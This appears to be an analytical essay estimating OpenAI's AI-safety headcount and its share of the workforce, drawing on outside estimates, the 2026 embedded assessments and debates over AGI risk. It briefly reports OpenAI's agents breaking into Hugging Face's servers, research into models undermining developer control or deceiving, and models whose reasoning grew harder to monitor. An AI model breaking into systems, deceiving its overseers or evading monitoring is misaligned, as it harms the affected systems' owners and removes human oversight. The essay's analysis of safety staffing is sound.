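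The European code comes closer, because companies that sign it promise that management will give the people responsible for severe risks suitable resources, including staff. European officials could therefore ask whether OpenAI has enough people for the job, but the code doesn't require the company to tell the public how many it has.

A law requiring a staff count would first have to define the work being counted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A count of "staff working on catastrophic risk" could therefore depend on which framework's definition it used.

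### The embedded assessments of November 2026

It is unclear whether outside researchers working inside OpenAI can count its safety staff. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

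The assignments of Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire concern OpenAI's models and the safeguards around them, and none covers staffing. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

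They might still come across relevant facts. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that only two people read the alerts from the system that monitors OpenAI's models. This would matter to Apollo, because one of its questions is whether anyone would detect a model working against the company. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

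The assessors have less access than an ordinary employee, who can usually find out who is on which team from a staff directory or the member list of a chat channel. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time".

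Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable but falls short of Altman's promise. Even if OpenAI had fully kept that promise, the assessors would probably have spent their few weeks on the models rather than on counting staff, which is a better use of the time. For the same reason, the programme is unlikely to produce a headcount.

### Is the silence suspicious?

OpenAI has some ordinary reasons not to publish a safety headcount. Its researchers move between teams and may spend only part of their time on safety, but the institute asked for full-time equivalents and accepted an approximate figure. There is also no agreed definition of safety work, but that is a weaker reason to refuse the institute's survey, which supplied a definition, than to refuse a journalist.

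Competition for staff is a more serious concern. Anthropic had already hired several researchers who left in 2024, and OpenAI would be foolish to publish a directory of those who remain. A total headcount would be much less useful to recruiters, who can already find names on OpenAI's research papers. Headcounts for each small team would reveal more, because a rival could see which research OpenAI was expanding.

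OpenAI also has a less innocent reason not to publish a safety headcount, which is that any later fall would be news. If it reported 100 people one year and 90 the next because ten had moved to another team, it would have to explain the difference to people inclined to think the worst. Publishing nothing avoids this, but it also makes a real decline easier to hide.

Silence alone is weak evidence of a decline. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's AGI safety staff grew or shrank. A company whose staff had shrunk would nearly always withhold the number, say 95% of the time. A company whose staff had grown might withhold it 75% of the time, since three of the other four companies that answered the July 2026 survey gave no number. The probability that OpenAI's staff shrank, given its silence, is then

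**(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.56**

which is barely above the 50% they started with. The 95% is a guess, and nobody outside the other companies knows whether their teams grew, but the result will be close to 50% whenever companies with good numbers usually keep quiet too.

Only OpenAI can settle the question of its safety staffing, because it can check its own staff records. It therefore has little ground to complain if people use the available estimates.

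OpenAI could test Kokotajlo's claim without naming anyone. It would have to say how many people worked mainly on AGI safety on 1 January 2024, how many of them were still employees that August, and what definition it used. The number who do such work today would also show whether new hires had made up for the losses.

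## Outside counts and the share of OpenAI's workforce

Two outsiders have estimated OpenAI's alignment and safety headcount, which the company won't publish. One estimated about 200 people and the other 25. Most of the gap probably comes from what each counted as safety work.

### Olson's estimate of about 200

The larger number comes from a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson called her count "a rough estimate". Her figures are available second-hand in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a site that curates news. According to Mentat, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, and two or three are at xAI.

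Mentat also notes that the column doesn't define "safety" or disclose how Olson counted. Her 200 could therefore include people who investigate misuse or write policy, as well as researchers.

Kolter gave the same figure for OpenAI in court two months later, which is good support for Olson's number if the two came from separate sources. But Kolter probably relied on the company's managers, and if Olson's number also came from OpenAI, the two agree because they share a source.

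On these figures, OpenAI has a larger share of its workforce in safety than its competitors do. It has 200 safety staff among roughly 4,500 employees, or 4.4%. Subtracting those from the four-company totals leaves about 173 safety staff among 6,500 people at the other three companies, or 2.7%. The comparison is fair only if Olson used the same definition of safety staff for all four companies, and there is some reason to doubt that she did.

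### McAleese's estimate of 25

The doubt comes from the smaller estimate. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese tried to measure the whole field of AI safety. He listed about 70 organisations doing technical research and nearly 50 doing other work such as policy. He estimated that OpenAI had 15 full-time equivalents (FTE) in the technical list and 10 in the governance list.

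When a reader asked how he had reached these numbers, McAleese said he had looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and that the final estimate was "an intuitive guess based on this information". He meant to include teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss large numbers of staff who work on safety some of the time.

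His method works for a small nonprofit that lists all its staff on its website, but it works poorly for OpenAI because the company had closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness by 2025 and moved people to teams whose names may not mention safety. The July 2026 merger that Stan reported will have made the count even harder to repeat.

Several commenters thought the numbers were too low. One was surprised that the list had only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's team had passed 40. A third noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones for the same years. This commenter reasoned that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been doing the work all along, he was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100%. That correction would raise the OpenAI estimate from 25 to between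 38 and 50.

McAleese called it a good observation but offered two other explanations. He had added more organisations and changed how he filled in past years. His 2022 analysis assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. The second change would raise the old figures even if his current ones were right, so the commenter's correction is probably too large.

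The same shortcut matters more for OpenAI's history. McAleese's data lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI in 2016, 2023 and 2025, so his graphs could not show any loss of staff in 2024.

The governance figure looks even less reliable. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a commenter called Sean asked why the analysis included DeepMind but not other leading companies with safety or governance teams, such as OpenAI. McAleese said he would include more of them. OpenAI now appears in the governance list with 10 people, the same number he gives DeepMind, which suggests a placeholder more than a count.

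Other comparisons also suggest that 15 is too low. A count of 15 would make OpenAI's technical safety staff about half the size of METR, which has 31 people in the same list. It would also mean about two people for each of the seven safety "subteams and projects" that OpenAI reported to the Future of Life Institute that December.

Olson's figure of 200 for OpenAI may not be comparable to her figures for the other companies. Her total leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and DeepMind together, roughly twice the 80 on McAleese's lists, but her OpenAI figure is eight times his. A year's hiring might explain some of the difference, but not why it is so much larger at OpenAI. Either McAleese missed far more people there than at the other two companies, or Olson's 200 covers a broader set of jobs than her figures for those companies.

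McAleese's figure of 25 is close in scope to Kokotajlo's group, since both include technical and governance staff and exclude most people working on current products. But it doesn't confirm that 16 people remained in August 2024, because it includes anyone hired since and is a guess that might be off by half.

### How many people OpenAI employs

Calculating a share from any of these counts requires the company's total headcount at about the same time. OpenAI doesn't regularly publish that either, but reporters have given a figure every few months.

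| Date | Total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 770 | Obsolete |
| October 2024 | About 1,700 | Obsolete |
| November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times, in Tetley |
| July 2026 | About 4,500 | Palazzolo |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 (target) | Financial Times, in Tetley |

The first two figures come from the same Obsolete article. It also reports that over 700 of the 770 employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so the 770 figure dates from the week of the boardroom crisis. More than half of the people at the company the following October had joined after that week.

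If OpenAI hired at a steady pace between the two dates, it had about 1,550 employees when Kokotajlo spoke to Fortune that August. Dividing his figure of 16 people by the 2026 workforce of 4,500 would make the group's share look about a third of what it was.

The later figures come mainly from The Information, a technology news site that keeps an organisation chart of the company. Palazzolo and Muppidi gave "more than 3,000" in the 26 November 2025 version of *OpenAI*, and Palazzolo gave "roughly 4,500" in the 16 July 2026 version.

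The hiring target is less certain. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Weeks earlier, Altman had told a livestreamed town hall that the company was looking to "dramatically slow down" its hiring, according to Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*. That statement is hard to reconcile with a plan to nearly double headcount, although the plan may have changed in those weeks or Altman may have meant slower growth in percentage terms.

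The July figure suggests that OpenAI had barely grown since March, unless The Information hadn't updated that line. The data site TrueUp lists 7,000 employees, up 90% in twelve months, which would put the company well on the way to 8,000. That implies about 3,700 employees a year earlier, consistent with "more than 3,000" in November 2025. The Information has reporters who cover OpenAI closely, so 4,500 is a slightly better figure for mid-2026.

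### From headcounts to shares

With totals for each date, the shares are easy to work out:

| Group | Size | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI safety staff, at the start | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| Those who remained in August 2024 | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Safety Systems, November 2024 | 80 | 1,700 | 4.7% |
| McAleese's technical and governance staff, 2025 | 25 | 3,000 | 0.8% |
| All safety work, 2026 (Olson, Kolter) | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |

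Narrow definitions give a share of about 1% of OpenAI's workforce from late 2024 onwards, and broad ones give between 4% and 5%.

Comparing numbers from different clusters can make the share appear to rise or fall, because the numbers count different groups. Using Kokotajlo's 30 for 2023 and Weng's 80 for 2024, the share rises from 3.9% to 4.7%, despite the departures in 2024. If the starting figure is instead the hundred or more people whom Leike described as involved in practical alignment, the share falls from at least 13% to 4.7%.

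The broad share was 4.7% in 2024 and 4.4% in 2026, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff kept pace with the company, because the 2024 figure includes only Weng's 80, who were all in one unit. If the other units already had 50 safety staff in 2024, the broad share was 7.6% that year and has since fallen by more than two-fifths.

### Why the narrow share fell

Only the first two rows of the table follow a single group over time. Its share of the company fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, or roughly fourfold, which sounds much worse than losing "nearly half" of the staff. The difference is that the company was also growing. The fall is the product of two factors, one for departures and one for growth:

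**(30 / 16) × (1,700 / 770) ≈ 1.9 × 2.2 ≈ 4.1**

The company's growth reduced the share slightly more than the departures did. If nobody had left, the 30 would still have gone from 3.9% of the company to 1.8%. If the 14 had left and the company had stayed at 770 people, the share would have fallen to 2.1%.

Multiplying factors is better here than subtracting percentages, because subtraction splits the loss differently depending on which change is counted first. Growth and departures happened at the same time, so neither order is correct. Counting growth first attributes 2.1 of the 3.0 percentage points lost to growth and 0.8 to departures. Counting departures first attributes 1.8 points to departures and 1.1 to growth.

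The company headcounts and Kokotajlo's figures come from different dates, and the mismatch is enough to change whether company growth or departures contributed more to the fall in share. Kokotajlo described an exodus "in 2024", but the headcount of 770 is from November 2023, and the headcount of 1,700 is from two months after he gave his figure of 16. If hiring was steady, the company had about 890 people at the start of January and 1,550 in late August. The share then fell 3.3-fold, from 3.4% to 1.0%, with growth contributing a factor of 1.7 and departures a factor of 1.9. The safest conclusion is that the two mattered about equally.

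A bigger problem is that the count of 16 most likely leaves out new hires, while the 1,700 total includes them. The 0.9% is therefore the share of OpenAI's staff who belonged to the original thirty. If the company hired anyone else to work on AGI safety, the share working on it was higher. With ten new hires, for instance, it would have been 1.5%, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.

Some of the departures would have happened anyway. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. That means roughly 30% left each year over about five years. Several of them left together to found Anthropic, so this rate doesn't measure normal turnover. Even at that high rate, about 24 of the 30 would have remained after eight months, or 1.4% of the company.

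OpenAI could have kept the share steady by hiring. At 1,700 employees, 3.9% is 66 people, so it would have needed about 50 new AGI safety staff in addition to the 16. If the rest of the company lost few staff, that is around one in twenty of the people it hired that year. It is also far more people than the whole group had at the start, and a team that more than doubles in a year spends much of its time training newcomers.

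The rest of the field was also growing more slowly than the AI industry. McAleese found that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by 21% a year since 2010, while one of his commenters estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40%. If OpenAI had kept all thirty people and expanded the group at the field's average rate, the group would have reached about 36 people, or 2.1% of the company. The company more than doubled in size, so the group's share was almost certain to fall, but it did not have to fall fourfold.

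### Does a small share show OpenAI's priorities?

Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. OpenAI chose which jobs to advertise and how much to pay for them, and it had enough money to add over 900 people in eleven months. If it had considered AGI safety one of its most urgent problems, more of the new jobs would probably have been in safety.

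However, "the rest of the company" includes people whose work doesn't affect how dangerous its models are. If a company with 30 safety researchers, 300 other researchers and 440 other staff hired 930 salespeople and support staff, its safety share would drop from 3.9% to 1.8%. It would still have one safety researcher for every ten other researchers, and its models would be no riskier than before. OpenAI's actual hiring was surely more mixed. Tetley reported that staff hired in 2026 would work largely in product development, engineering, research and sales, and some of the research posts may well be in safety.

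The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would be a much better measure of whether safety work is keeping up than the safety share of all employees, but no public source seems to give it for OpenAI. The roles filled by the next few hundred hires would also be more informative than the current makeup of the workforce. To stay at 4.4% with 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 355 safety staff by Olson's broad definition, or 155 more than it has. If it added no safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%. Counting hires would still miss safety staff who join through acquisitions. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, a startup that makes tools for testing the security of AI agents.

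A headcount also gives everyone equal weight, though Sutskever apparently mattered more to Superalignment's supply of computing power than all his colleagues together. The staff share also leaves out computing power. Had OpenAI met its 20% computing pledge, the staff share would have greatly understated the resources devoted to safety. The reported shortfall made that understatement smaller, but the headcount was the same either way.

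Authority over launches matters at least as much as headcount. Ten people whose test results can stop a release probably do more for safety than a hundred whose reports managers can ignore. OpenAI's critics and defenders disagree about how much authority its safety staff have, and the share of employees who work on safety doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff depend on outside experts, and that the freedom to work with them without fear "is itself an essential safety mechanism". A company could double its safety staff and still be less safe if the new people were afraid to object.

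Their own case also shows how much a headcount can leave out. Three people are 1.5% of 200, but Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni worked on the same investigation. According to the letter, Korbak had also helped find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI could replace all three within a month and report no change in headcount, but the replacements would need much longer to learn what the three knew.

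The share is too low as a measure of safety effort because people outside the safety teams contribute too. It can also be too high, since someone in a safety job may spend most of the week on routine work for the next product launch.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts research instead of researchers, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. Its author introduces the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what he wants to know. The same warning applies to the share of staff who work on safety, and for OpenAI that measurement isn't even accurate.

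The share of OpenAI's staff working on safety is therefore weak evidence about the company's priorities. The departures are better evidence, because the people who left had chosen safety work and knew how the company treated it, and several explained what was wrong.

### If the risk is overdone

Some prominent researchers dispute the underlying assumption that a company like OpenAI should have many people working on AGI safety. In the same article that gave Kokotajlo's figures, Goldman reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, considered the AI safety community's focus on threats to humanity overhyped. They thought AGI was decades away and that AI could help with what they saw as the true existential risks, such as climate change and future pandemics. They also feared that worry about AGI, often from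 researchers funded by groups with ties to effective altruism, would lead to laws that stifle innovation and punish model developers.

If they were right, Kokotajlo's numbers would not be alarming. Sixteen people might be a sensible number to study a distant problem, and the fourteen who left could do more good elsewhere.

Their argument about laws doesn't bear on staffing, though. Someone can oppose a bill like SB 1047 and still want OpenAI to employ more safety researchers, and an opponent of regulation has some reason to prefer that companies handle the problem themselves. AI's usefulness against pandemics also doesn't show that it is safe, since the same knowledge of biology could help someone start one.

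Goldman also replied that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, such as stopping them from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons, came from people working on AGI safety. A company that cut this research because AGI was far off could end up with worse products in the meantime. How much worse depends on whether the next useful method also comes from long-term research, which nobody can know in advance.

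The argument depended mostly on the claim that AGI is decades away, which looks much less plausible now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It notes that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow that process. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, who ran its alignment research for a few months in 2024.

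Employees of AI companies aren't neutral judges of how powerful AI is about to become, because their shares are worth more if it becomes very powerful. But that financial interest doesn't easily explain why they would ask for the means to slow their own work down.

Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI. That is about 9% of its staff and roughly twice the number of people Kolter said were working on safety there. This suggests that concern about the risk was much more common at OpenAI than jobs devoted to it, although signing a statement takes only a few minutes.

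OpenAI can't easily use Ng, Li and LeCun's view to defend a small AGI safety staff, because the company exists to build AGI and its chief scientist has signed a warning about how quickly AI may advance.
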